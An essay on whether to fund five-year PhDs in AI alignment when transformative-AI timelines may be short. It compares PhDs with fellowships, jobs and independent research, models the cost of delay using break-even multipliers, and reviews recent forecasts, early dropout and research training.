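# Whether to fund five-year PhDs in AI alignment when timelines are short

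## What a PhD involves, what the alternatives are, and why timelines matter

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It includes both experiments on existing models and mathematical or conceptual work on systems that do not exist yet.

AI alignment is a young field. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that only around 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risk from AI in 2022. Most people who direct such research hold a PhD, which universities award after several years of supervised research and a thesis. Some researchers and funders now doubt that this route still makes sense, because they expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) within a few years. If they are right, a student who enrols now may graduate too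 late to help.

### How a machine learning PhD works

The usual degree for this purpose is a PhD in machine learning. Admission depends almost entirely on showing that one can already do good research, according to *Machine Learning PhDs*, an older profile of the degree by 80,000 Hours. Grades count for less than finished papers and letters from researchers the admissions committee knows. For a top-20 programme, 80,000 Hours suggests something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference. An applicant may well need a year or two as a research assistant to get that far, and official figures for the length of a PhD don't include that time.

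The application calendar adds more time. Computer science applicants to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, must now apply by 1 December to start the following September. EPFL's *EDIC Application* requires three letters of recommendation and a statement of purpose. A central committee decides, so applicants don't need a supervisor in advance. EPFL's *EDIC InfoSession* (2025) describes this arrangement as similar to the American one.

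The next stage varies by country. American students take classes for roughly the first two years. The machine learning PhD at Georgia Tech, for instance, requires four core courses, five electives and two courses from outside the subject. Students also sit a qualifying exam, which Georgia Tech's *Doctor of Philosophy with a major in Machine Learning* describes as a semester of independent reading in the literature followed by an oral exam. They then write a research proposal, carry out the research and defend a thesis. British students start research straight away, without classes. EPFL falls between the two. Its first-year students take at least one advanced course, join research projects, pass a candidacy exam and teach.

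The most important person in a PhD is the supervisor, a professor who advises on which projects to choose and criticises the results. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in a post written in the voice of the alignment researcher Adam Gleave, describe something close to an apprenticeship. New students often work on the ideas of older students or postdocs, and switch to their own after the first year or two. Professors divide their attention among several students, and EPFL's computer science programme has about five PhD students for each faculty member.

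Students publish as they go, mostly at conferences. The thesis is either one long study of a topic or, more often in the US, a collection of papers on related topics. A student who writes the second kind publishes much of the work well before graduating, so other researchers don't have to wait until the end of the degree to use it.

### How long it takes and who pays

Computer science PhD graduates in the US in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme. This figure comes from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, which draws on a survey of new doctorate holders by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Counted from the start of graduate school, which for many includes a separate master's degree, the median is 6.8 years. Both medians exclude students who left without finishing. UC Berkeley's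 electrical engineering and computer science department gave 5.5 to 6 years as its norm in its 2022–23 guide.

In the UK, UKRI, the main public funder of research, usually supports full-time students for three to four years, though a student can take longer to finish. In continental Europe, the typical length varies by university and field. The computational linguistics department at the University of Zurich estimates three to four years of full-time work. EPFL gives four years as typical across subjects, but four to six for computer science.

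British PhDs are shorter than American ones partly because European programmes often require a master's degree first. Programmes without that requirement tend to run a year or two longer. But if two people who already hold a master's degree start in the same autumn, the one in Britain may well finish about two years before the one in America, which is a big difference when timelines are short.

Few PhD students pay their own way. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 7.5% of the 2024 graduates in computer and information sciences named their own resources as their main source. Research assistantships and traineeships supported 57.7%, teaching assistantships 15.9%, and fellowships or grants 14.9%. A research assistant typically draws pay from a professor's grant and works, more or less closely, on the research it funds. 87% of computer science students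 also had some or all of their tuition waived.

UKRI pays PhD students through their universities. For 2026/27 the minimum stipend is £21,805 a year, or £23,805 in London, plus £5,238 towards fees, according to *Research Council funding*, a page from the British careers service Prospects. Across all subjects, UKRI funded 22% fewer new doctoral students in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, although its annual spending rose by 32% in cash terms.

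In continental Europe a PhD is often a job. According to EPFL's *Basic Principles*, a laboratory generally employs the student full-time throughout, and the salary in computer science is about 55,000 Swiss francs a year. German students have less security. According to *BuWiK 2025*, a national survey of early-career researchers, half of them live mainly on a post at a university or research institute, and the average contract ran for 29.6 months in 2019 (Konsortium BuWiK, 2025). A contract that short will rarely cover a whole doctorate. The Zurich department offers no doctoral scholarships, so its students must find a university post, work elsewhere or raise the money themselves.

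A doctoral grant pays for a student's stipend, fees or research costs during a PhD. How much a philanthropist can achieve with one depends partly on where the student studies. In much of American computer science, the grant goes to someone whom a university would have paid anyway, while in Zurich the student might be unable to start without it.

### The alternatives

A research fellowship is a mentored research programme that lasts months and leads to no degree. One of the best known is run by MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment and security researchers. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme lasted ten weeks in Berkeley and London, with mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Fellows develop a project with one or more mentors and gain independence as they go, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. MATS paid them $5,000 a month and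 covered housing, meals and computing. It says that over 80% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so the longest version takes about fifteen months in total. In Anthropic's own programme, fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic researchers propose and supervise. The company pays $3,850 a week in the US and requires no PhD. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time.

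Jobs at AI companies and nonprofits have no set length. The employer pays and a manager supervises, usually within an agenda the organisation has already chosen. These jobs are hard to get, though 80,000 Hours knows of exceptionally talented people who moved into them from other quantitative fields in under a year. Google DeepMind's safety team once told would-be research engineers that it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests. Pay is far above a doctoral stipend, and Gleave warns that people who get used to it find it painful to drop to a student's income later.

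Independent research means working without an employer or a degree programme, usually on savings or a small grant, for as long as the money lasts. Independent researchers have no supervisor by default, so they have to persuade someone experienced to supervise them. Gleave and colleagues say most people need a minimum of about an hour of supervision every other week, which is much more than occasional comments on a draft.

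### Research leads and research contributors

Much of the disagreement about PhDs comes from people picturing different jobs. A research lead generates and selects ideas, sets direction and supervises others. A research contributor mainly carries out research that someone else directs, often as an engineer. Leads need enough programming or mathematics to test ideas, but their distinguishing skill is judging which ideas deserve months of work. Contributors need to be very good at building things and running experiments.

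There is little dispute about how to become a contributor. Gleave and colleagues think people entering AI safety undervalue PhDs, but they still advise anyone who wants to become a strong empirical contributor to join a good team as an engineer, because they will learn faster there. The dispute is about how to become a lead. Gleave thinks neither engineering jobs nor independent research usually produces leads, and 80,000 Hours calls a PhD practically the default for anyone who wants to become one. It also notes that contributors sometimes become leads on the job, and that the line between the roles has blurred at some large AI companies. It is harder to tell how much of a lead's skill comes from the PhD and how much from the kind of person who gets into one.

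Funders have little reason to pay for PhDs if they believe alignment mainly lacks engineers to carry out known plans. If they believe it lacks people with good plans, they have to consider how long such people take to train, which Gleave estimates is about five years.

### What a timeline is

That figure has to be weighed against when transformative AI will arrive. A timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. People often quote theirs as a single year, commonly the half-life, the time within which they see a 50% chance of arrival. Timelines are short when much of the probability falls within about five years.

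A median forecast for transformative AI doesn't show how long a PhD student might have to do useful work after graduating. Suppose two people both put a 50% chance on its arriving within five years. The first puts nearly all the remaining probability on the three years after that, while the second spreads it over the following three decades. Both forecasts give a student who starts a five-year PhD today an even chance of graduating in time. But a student who does would have a few years of useful work at best under the first forecast, and quite possibly decades under the second.

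Gleave and colleagues find training as a lead unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much more attractive if it is ten years away, because that would leave about five years to work as one. Someone who puts a 50% probability on it arriving within five years has to weigh both cases, which requires calculating how much is lost to the delay from training.

There are three arguments against funding PhDs. First, a student who starts in September 2027 and takes the American median of 5.7 years will graduate in spring 2033, and if timelines are short, there is a large chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. Second, fellowships and jobs can put capable people to work on alignment within months, often without requiring a doctorate. Third, universities and governments already pay for most machine learning PhDs, so a philanthropist's money may change very little.

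One argument for funding alignment PhDs is that the field lacks people who can choose good problems and supervise others, and most people who do this now have PhDs. Students also contribute research before they graduate, and they can leave early if the evidence changes. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and if it takes fifteen years, the field will badly need research leads whom it could start training now.

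### The student's question and the funder's question

Both cases conflate two decisions that different people make. The student decides whether to enrol by comparing the offers they have. 80,000 Hours tells students that their fit for a particular PhD probably matters more than the date of transformative AI, because the roles open to one person differ so much in impact. Similarly, Gleave says that, for example, an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. The student also has to live on the stipend and cope with work that many people find isolating.

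A funder deciding whether to pay for a PhD should compare the grant's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it, with that of everything else the same money could buy. If a student already has a good supervisor and an assistantship that leaves room for alignment work, the student may be right to enrol and the funder may be right to keep its money. If the only assistantship on offer ties the student to an unrelated project, the student should perhaps take a job instead, but a grant would make the PhD the better choice.

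A funder can also hedge by supporting some fellows in case transformative AI comes early and some doctoral students in case it comes late, whereas a student has only one career. But the funder should consider the student's time as well as its own money. If a grant draws a strong engineer out of an alignment team and into a PhD, the field loses several years of that engineer's work, even if the stipend is small.

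## How much a five-year delay costs, and whether a student can leave early

Taking a strong engineer out of an alignment team for five years does little harm if transformative AI is forty years away, but a lot if it is six years away. Most people's forecasts include both possibilities, so an estimate of the harm has to average over many arrival dates.

### Lawsen's calculation

In early 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a quick attempt at this. Lawsen started from a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, where the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was July 2027. The forecasters gave 2027 itself only a 7% chance. They gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before August 2024 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

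Suppose someone puts off direct work for six years, until January 2029. In the forecast, 41% of the probability was after that date and 9% was on the question having already resolved, which left 91% still open. The delayed career therefore keeps 41/91, or about 45%, of its value. The break-even multiplier is how many times more valuable per year the person's later work must be for the PhD to match starting direct work now. In this case it is 91/41, or about 2.2.

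Lawsen didn't want anyone to take 2.2 literally. The sum treats all work after AGI as useless, which Lawsen thought very unlikely, and forecasts like this one are not very reliable. Lawsen's response to the second problem was to flatten the distribution, which moves probability from the middle towards both ends. The added probability on late dates makes a PhD look better, but Lawsen admitted that the added probability on very early dates makes waiting look worse.

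Another problem is that the sum counts the scenarios in which AGI arrives after graduation, but not the years of work that fit into each. If AGI arrives in January 2030, the delayed researcher gets one year of useful work, while someone who started straight away gets seven. Lawsen's method counts this scenario in full for the delayed career, although the delayed researcher's work would have to be seven times as valuable per year to catch up.

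This can change the multiplier a lot. The two people in the earlier example both give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, but one puts the rest of the probability in the next three years and the other spreads it over thirty. If a five-year PhD involves no useful work, Lawsen's method gives both of them a multiplier of 2. If we count years instead, and assume that the probability within each stretch is even, the person with the narrow forecast can expect 4.5 years of useful work by starting now and 0.75 after a PhD, so they need a multiplier of 6. The person with the wide forecast can expect 11.25 years by starting now and 7.5 after a PhD, so they need a multiplier of only 1.5, despite having the same median and the same chance of graduating in time.

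### Counting years of useful work

A simple model makes it possible to count years without drawing up a full forecast. Assume that the chance of transformative AI arriving is the same every year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and that work is worth nothing afterwards. If the half-life is h years, the chance that a student graduates from a five-year PhD before AI arrives is

S = 2^(−5/h).

With a half-life of five years, S is 50%. With a half-life of ten, it is 71%.

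With a constant yearly risk of AI arriving, someone who starts direct work now and a student who graduates before AI arrives can each expect the same number of useful years, E, from the day they start. A student has probability S of graduating before AI arrives, and so expects S × E useful years after graduation. The other (1 − S) × E fall during the PhD.

Let a year of direct work be worth 1, a year of work during the PhD w, and a year of work after it m. The PhD matches direct work when

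w(1 − S) + mS = 1,

because E appears in every term and cancels. Solving for m gives the break-even multiplier:

m = (1 − w(1 − S)) / S.

| Half-life | Chance of graduating in time (S) | Multiplier if PhD work is worth nothing (w = 0) | Multiplier if PhD work is worth half (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.17 | 2.09 |

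When w is zero, m equals 1/S, which is what Lawsen's method would give. So the shortcut of counting scenarios is exact if the yearly risk is constant, but inaccurate when a forecast concentrates its probability just after graduation.

The value of w matters about as much as the timeline. If a student's research is as useful as the job they turned down, then w is 1, the multiplier is 1, and the PhD causes no delay, however short timelines are. Lawsen thought a PhD was usually closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school, except during the classes at the start of an American degree. Lawsen's examples were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns published in the second year of a PhD.

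Readers who commented on the post by Gleave and colleagues also disagreed about this. One pointed out that students spend most of their time on research, so a student who works on alignment from the start gives up rather little. Another, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought that a student outside AI safety would waste most of the five years on only loosely relevant work. That commenter guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, which is the skill the PhD is supposed to teach.

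The required multiplier also rises with the length of the degree. With a half-life of five years and w at zero, it is 1.74 for a four-year British PhD and 2.20 for an American PhD of the median length, 5.7 years.

### Where the model could mislead

The table undervalues taking a job because it assumes that people don't improve at work. Suppose that after five years in a job a person's work would be worth 1.5 times what it was at the start. With a half-life of five years and w at 0.5, the PhD graduate's work would then have to be worth 2.0 times that starting value, rather than 1.5 times, for the PhD to break even. However, as Lawsen noted, people who go straight into a job often spend the first couple of years learning the basics, so their early years may be worth less than the model assumes. That would make w larger, since w compares a student's work with the work they would otherwise be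 doing.

Assuming that work is worth nothing after transformative AI arrives undervalues the PhD if human researchers can still contribute then. The assumption could also overvalue the PhD, because AI may take over most alignment research some time before it transforms society. In that case, the formula should use the shorter half-life, which measures the time until AI can do the researcher's job.

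The model also treats every year as equally valuable. Early research has more time to influence other people's work, but researchers working later can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Finally, the yearly risk may not be constant. If it is low now and rises steeply around the time a student would graduate, the true multiplier is higher than the one in the table, as with the narrow forecast above. The multiplier is lower if the risk falls over time, which could happen because AI that hasn't arrived by 2032 is probably harder to build than people thought.

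### "In ten years" and "within ten years"

Gleave argues that a ten-year timeline leaves enough time to work as a research lead. One commenter objected that this holds only if transformative AI arrives *in* about ten years. Someone who thinks it will probably arrive *within* ten years has to allow for it arriving in one year as well as in nine. Depending on how the probability is distributed over those years, the commenter wrote, that person should start doing research as soon as possible. People often treat "probably within ten years" as "in about ten years" without noticing.

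The commenter is right about the slide, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because replacing a fixed date ten years away with a ten-year half-life makes the PhD look better. If AI arrives in exactly ten years, a student whose PhD work is worthless gets five useful years out of ten and needs a multiplier of 2 to break even. If the yearly risk is constant and the half-life is ten years, the student needs only 1.41. The half-life adds the possibility that AI arrives next year, but it also adds a 25% chance that AI takes more than twenty years, and it raises the average wait to about 14 years. One reply made part of this point by noting that a half-life is shorter than the corresponding mean.

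Another reply was that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario. Research quality is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best work is worth many times more than typical work. So a PhD could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, and three times the quality for half the time is still a gain of 50%. In the model, a threefold improvement more than makes up for the delay with a half-life of ten years or five. With a half-life of three years, it falls just short if work done during the PhD is worthless, but is comfortably enough if that work is worth half as much as direct work.

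The argument then depends on whether a PhD makes someone's research roughly three times better. Some researchers are far better than others, but this doesn't show that a PhD can make a weaker researcher that much better. Even the person who made the argument thought that people motivated by existential risk should generally avoid PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

### What current forecasts imply

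Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely, partly because they are about different events. The shortest comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

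An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced the forecasters most. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The middle of the forecasters' range is a 50% chance by the start of 2028, a half-life of about 1.14 years. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though the forecasters are calling for a pause. Anyone who thinks a pause is likely would need a longer half-life.

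Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) at the end of June that superintelligence could arrive in roughly two to three years, though he acknowledged it could take 10 to 20. In late July, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030. The median for a "weakly general" system, a lower bar, was September 2027.

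The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the other end of the range. It reports an April and May survey that defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047.

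Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' probability reaches 50% in about 2057, a half-life of roughly 31 years.

| Forecast | Event | Approximate half-life | Multiplier, w = 0 | Multiplier, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, middle of range | AI that automates all white-collar work | 1.14 years | 21 | 11 |
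| Irving, interviewed by Reed | Superintelligence | 2.5 years | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | 4.3 years | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 31 years | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The half-lives and multipliers come from applying the constant-risk model to each forecast, not from the forecasters themselves. At a half-life of 31 years, the model makes the PhD look slightly better than it should because it ignores retirement. With a forty-year career, the multiplier for w = 0 is about 1.2.

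On the shortest forecast, a PhD is almost hopeless as preparation for later work, because it would require a twentyfold improvement, which hardly anyone achieves. Even a research fellowship with a long extension, lasting about fifteen months in total, would need a multiplier of 2.1 if fellows produced nothing useful during it. On the longest forecast, timelines hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether the PhD is any good.

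There is reason to distrust the long forecast, because experts and superforecasters have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows this by scoring predictions against the past 18 months. In December 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one that its AI agents had found, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who sits on the same forecasting panel as the experts in the table, predicted in 2025 that AI would reach 97% on a hard mathematics benchmark in 2030. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

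Still, these mistakes were mostly about what AI can do and how much money it makes. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI wouldn't have had large effects on GDP and employment by now. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so a forecaster who was badly wrong about AI's mathematical ability may be less wrong about transformative AI.

The forecasts also change quickly in both directions. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, and by July 2026 it was back in 2030. A student who relied only on the median could have enrolled in autumn 2025 and regretted it by the following summer.

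The AI Futures Project's timelines have mostly become shorter this year. In a single quarter, its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the project reported that Brendan Halstead put 60% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Three months later, Halstead was among those who expected AI to replace researchers as well as coders in 2027.

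### Which timeline to plan for

Many people respond to this uncertainty by planning for the timeline in which they could do the most good, even if it isn't the most likely one. A 21-year-old with no research experience may be able to do almost nothing if superintelligence arrives in two years, but a lot if it arrives in fifteen. In that case they should mostly care about the fifteen-year scenario, even if they think it's unlikely.

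Counting expected years of useful work already gives long timelines more weight than their probability alone would. Someone might assign a 75% chance to a half-life of 2.5 years and a 25% chance to a half-life of 15 years, which is perhaps close to Irving's view. A PhD in which no useful work gets done would need a multiplier of 4 if the half-life were certain to be 2.5 years, but only 1.6 under this mixture. The slow scenario has a quarter of the probability but two thirds of the expected years of work, so it affects the answer more.

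That modest amount of doubt has a big effect, but the effect depends on a year of work being worth as much in the slow scenario as in the fast one. It may well be worth less, because if AI takes fifteen years, many more people will probably have joined the field and each will matter less, whereas if it takes two, the few people already able to help will do nearly all the work that ever gets done. If a year of work is worth five times as much in the fast scenario, the multiplier goes back up to about 2.5.

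A more practical objection is that people are bad at judging what they could do on a short timeline. Aspiring researchers who say they might as well do a PhD because they would have no impact if AI came soon tend to think only of research. They may be overlooking governance or public outreach, which can take much less training. They could also join a team already planning for short timelines, where inexperience matters less because someone else has chosen the problem.

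Small errors in the estimates could also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a student enrols because they think they would have eight times as much impact on a long timeline, while a short timeline is only seven times as likely. Neither number is nearly accurate enough to support a decision that close. The student would also have to spend five years acting as if the less likely scenario were true, which some people would find hard to keep up.

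A choice that makes sense for one person can also be bad for the field. If everyone with a comparative advantage in long timelines trains first, there will be less alignment research in the next few years, and less for other machine learning researchers to engage with. One reader made a similar argument to Lawsen, saying that shorter timelines should mean fewer PhDs overall and a higher bar for personal fit. Lawsen doubted that working out the right number of PhDs and then filling the places was a sensible way to allocate talent. That seems right as advice to students, since a student controls only one place. But a funder with a budget for both fellowships and doctoral grants is already choosing an allocation, even without intending to.

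### Leaving early

All of these sums are for someone who finishes the PhD. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, thinks people often make the mistake of assuming that someone who starts a PhD will finish it. In a 2025 interview for an 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggested to Nanda that this was a bad time to go away for four to six years to write a thesis. Nanda replied that people should treat a PhD as an environment for learning skills, and leave when something better comes along. If a student gets a research job at a serious organisation and expects it to go better than the PhD, the PhD has served its purpose. Students who aren't sure can often take a year's leave of absence and keep the option of returning.

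Nanda, who doesn't have a PhD, is unenthusiastic about the degree and half-joked in the same interview that the most important reason for an early start was to avoid wasting five years on a PhD. Nanda has also hired people out of PhDs, including Josh Engels, who was doing one in interpretability when Nanda persuaded him to drop out a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Nanda thinks this was the right decision but admits to being very biased.

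Daniel Ziegler left earlier, with less already secured. He dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

These cases show that leaving can work, but they are poor evidence about how often it does, because people hear about the student who left for DeepMind and not about the one who left and couldn't find a research job. The two cases also point to different conclusions about whether to start a PhD. Engels had already done excellent interpretability research as a student, which convinced Nanda to hire him. Ziegler needed six weeks of preparation, and someone in that position might have done just as well to apply before enrolling. Lawsen similarly said that starting a PhD without first checking whether one can get the job directly looks like a plain mistake.

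Completion statistics don't settle this either. The American median of 5.7 years leaves out everyone who quit, and a completion rate counts students like Engels the same as those who ran out of money or couldn't stand their supervisor. For someone worried about timelines, a high dropout rate could be good or bad news, depending on whether most of those who left had gone to better jobs or had just lost two years.

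Several things keep students in a PhD after they have reason to leave. International students' visas usually depend on enrollment. To leave, they may need an employer that can sponsor a new visa, and the paperwork can take months. A supervisor can't force a student to stay, but a student who wants another research job probably needs the supervisor's recommendation. Nanda has heard of supervisors who delay graduation for as long as possible to get more research out of their students, and a supervisor like that is unlikely to respond well to a student leaving early.

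Students are also reluctant to leave a degree after three years with nothing to show for it. This is partly a mistake, since those years are gone either way, but finishing can still be worthwhile. With two years left and a half-life of five years, finishing needs a multiplier of only 1.32, even if the remaining work is worthless. But that gain has to come from the last two years alone, not from what the student has already learned. If most of the learning happens in the first three years, a student may be right to enrol and also right to leave early.

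### How reassessment changes the sum

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or fifteen, and a student will know which after one year. A year of work during the PhD is worth half a year of direct work, and a year of work after graduation is worth m years of direct work. The table gives the value of each plan in years of direct work.

| Plan | AI arrives in 4 years | AI arrives in 15 years | Average |
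|---|---|---|---|
| Start direct work now | 4 | 15 | 9.5 |
| PhD, staying to the end | 2 | 2.5 + 10m | 2.25 + 5m |
| PhD, leaving after a year if AI is close | 3.5 | 2.5 + 10m | 3 + 5m |

A student who is determined to stay needs a multiplier of 1.45 to match direct work, while one who is prepared to leave early needs 1.30. If AI turns out to be close, the student who leaves loses half a year of work instead of two years.

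However, people with jobs can change their minds too. Someone could start work now, learn after a year that AI is fifteen years away, and enrol then. If they could enrol immediately, going straight into the PhD would be better only with a multiplier above 1.5, so the option of waiting would more than cancel the option of leaving. But someone who gets the news in September has to apply by December and start the following September, two years after they could first have enrolled. This delay strengthens the case for enrolling first, because it makes waiting too poor an option to affect the result, and the required multiplier stays at 1.30.

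Real evidence about timelines is also much less clear than this. If the student recognises a short timeline only half the time, the multiplier rises to about 1.38, halfway back to the figure for someone who never leaves. A student may also leave on a false alarm and give up a PhD that would have been worth finishing. A new forecast alone is a weak reason to quit, given how far the Metaculus median moved in 2025 and 2026. A concrete offer of better alignment work is a much stronger reason, because it would often be worth taking even if timelines turned out to be long.

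If a student leaves in the second year to do more valuable alignment research elsewhere, the funder should probably count the grant as a success, even though it produced no doctorate. Treating students who leave as failures, or making them repay money, gives them a reason to stay when leaving would do the most good.

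## What a PhD teaches compared with jobs, fellowships and independent research

If someone's half-life is five years and they would do no useful work during a PhD, the degree has to double the yearly value of their later work to be worthwhile. Nobody seems to have measured how much a PhD improves research. The argument that it could double the value of someone's research relies on a theory of how people learn to choose problems, and on the fact that many of today's research leads did PhDs.

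### How a student learns to judge ideas

Research taste, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, is slow to learn alone because testing an idea takes so long. Suppose a student thinks of a new way to detect when a language model is lying. Building it, running the experiments and interpreting the results could easily take six months, and if the method fails, the student has learned about only one idea.

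An experienced supervisor can help a student learn to judge research ideas faster. The student describes an idea, and the supervisor predicts whether it will work and explains why. The student compares this with their own guess, changes or drops the idea, and brings another the next week. Gleave and colleagues argue that students can get useful feedback this way every week instead of every six months. Over five years, that is more than 200 judgements, compared with about ten finished projects.

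A supervisor's judgement can be wrong, though, and a student who learned from only one person would pick up that person's blind spots. Gleave advises students to understand the thinking of as many good researchers as possible, including other professors, postdocs and older students. Students also have to finish projects, because people who only have ideas rarely get far in a technical field. A student who starts to disagree with the supervisor for good reasons is on the way to becoming a research lead.

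Gleave claims that people are more likely to get this training at a university than elsewhere, though none of it requires one. Professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience, which makes them comparable to senior team leads at AI companies. They also want their students to do well, because other academics judge them partly by their students' success. A student with a hands-off supervisor can use three to five years of funding to try two or more ambitious ideas, although Gleave admits that many people waste this freedom on safe, incremental work.

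PhD students learn to predict whether a project will work, but get little practice at judging whether it would matter for safety if it did. For alignment, this gap is probably more serious than the five years a PhD takes or the slower progress in engineering, because a research lead needs both kinds of judgement. Unless the people around them care about alignment, students may learn only the first kind in their research group and have to learn the second elsewhere, for instance at workshops or during an internship at a safety nonprofit.

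It's also unclear how much of the learning comes from the supervisor. In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, a 2022 forum discussion, the person who asked thought it depended entirely on the supervisor's taste and availability. They put the chance that a PhD improves a student's taste at about 70% with a good, available supervisor, and 20% if they knew nothing about the supervisor. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that students might also learn from talking often with each other, or from trying many ideas quickly. If Shah is right, a student with a mediocre supervisor could still learn a lot in a strong group, but so could someone on a research fellowship with capable peers.

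### What can go wrong

In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone who left a technical AI safety PhD in Germany describes a much worse place to learn. Projects last months or years, and students find out only long afterwards whether anyone will publish or use the work. They often work alone, meeting perhaps once a week with a supervisor who may not know their topic. People at companies and nonprofits typically talk to their managers more often and can learn from a team.

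Gleave's theory requires one meeting a week, which is about twice as often as the minimum Gleave recommends. So Gleave and the former student disagree less about how often students get feedback than about how useful it is. A supervisor who doesn't know the topic can't reliably predict which ideas will fail, so the student has to wait for the results. The former student also lists research taste among the good reasons to do a PhD, and thinks a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. They and Gleave mostly differ over how likely a student is to find a great mentor.

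Some students also lack the freedom that Gleave values, because their pay ties them to a professor's project or because the professor micromanages. They can still learn to run experiments carefully, but they get little practice choosing which ones to run.

*How to PhD* warns that students could finish the degree five years behind everyone else in thinking about which problems matter. It adds that people who have just finished a PhD seem, on average, a little less mature than people of the same age who spent those years in direct work. This is only an impression, but it's a reminder that people in jobs also get better at judging problems.

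Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher in the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues. He wrote that many PhD students learn actively bad methods and ways of drawing conclusions, and learn to write to sound clever instead of to explain. He added that some have incentives to commit fraud and many become possessive about ideas. If a student's only option is a supervisor who doesn't do clear and honest research, Habryka thinks almost any other job would prepare them better for a research career.

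Gleave agreed that such supervisors exist and that applicants should question a supervisor's students closely before accepting an offer, but disagreed that almost any job would be better, because PhD students learn basic good habits even without a great supervisor. They learn to compare a new method with a baseline, the result that a simpler or existing method would give. They also learn to repeat an experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting point, because a method can look better in a single run by luck, and to report confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. Gleave often finds these things missing from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher.

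This is a good reply to the claim that any job would be better, but a weak reason to spend five years on a PhD. A careful mentor could, in a few months, teach someone to use baselines and several random seeds, and Gleave's wording allows for this. It also leaves part of Habryka's objection unanswered. If a supervisor cares mainly about what reviewers will accept, weekly feedback will make the student better at predicting reviewers. The theory works only if the person giving the feedback has good judgement about what matters.

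### Mental health

The former student in Germany was unhappy and unproductive, and thinks PhDs are bad for people's mental health in general. Students work on hard problems, often alone, and can go months without encouragement. Reviewers may then reject their paper for poor reasons, or another group may publish the same result first.

Surveys can exaggerate how many PhD students are unhappy if those who are struggling are more likely to answer. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using Swedish medical records. About 7% of PhD students in the data receive a diagnosis of depression or medication for it in a given year. Their mental health was worse than that of their peers outside graduate school, but this could be because people prone to depression are more likely to enrol. To check, the study used a difference-in-differences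 design, which compared how students' health changed after they started a PhD with how their peers' health changed over the same period. It attributed at least 80% of the gap to time in the PhD programme.

PhDs probably harm some students' mental health, but most students don't need treatment for depression in any given year. The study doesn't show that a PhD is worse than other ways of becoming a research lead, because it compares students with people who mostly weren't trying to become research leads. Gleave's impression is that mental health may be just as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits, and better in more structured jobs. Gleave also suspects that much of the strain comes from trying to create something new with little feedback, which research leads have to do wherever they train.

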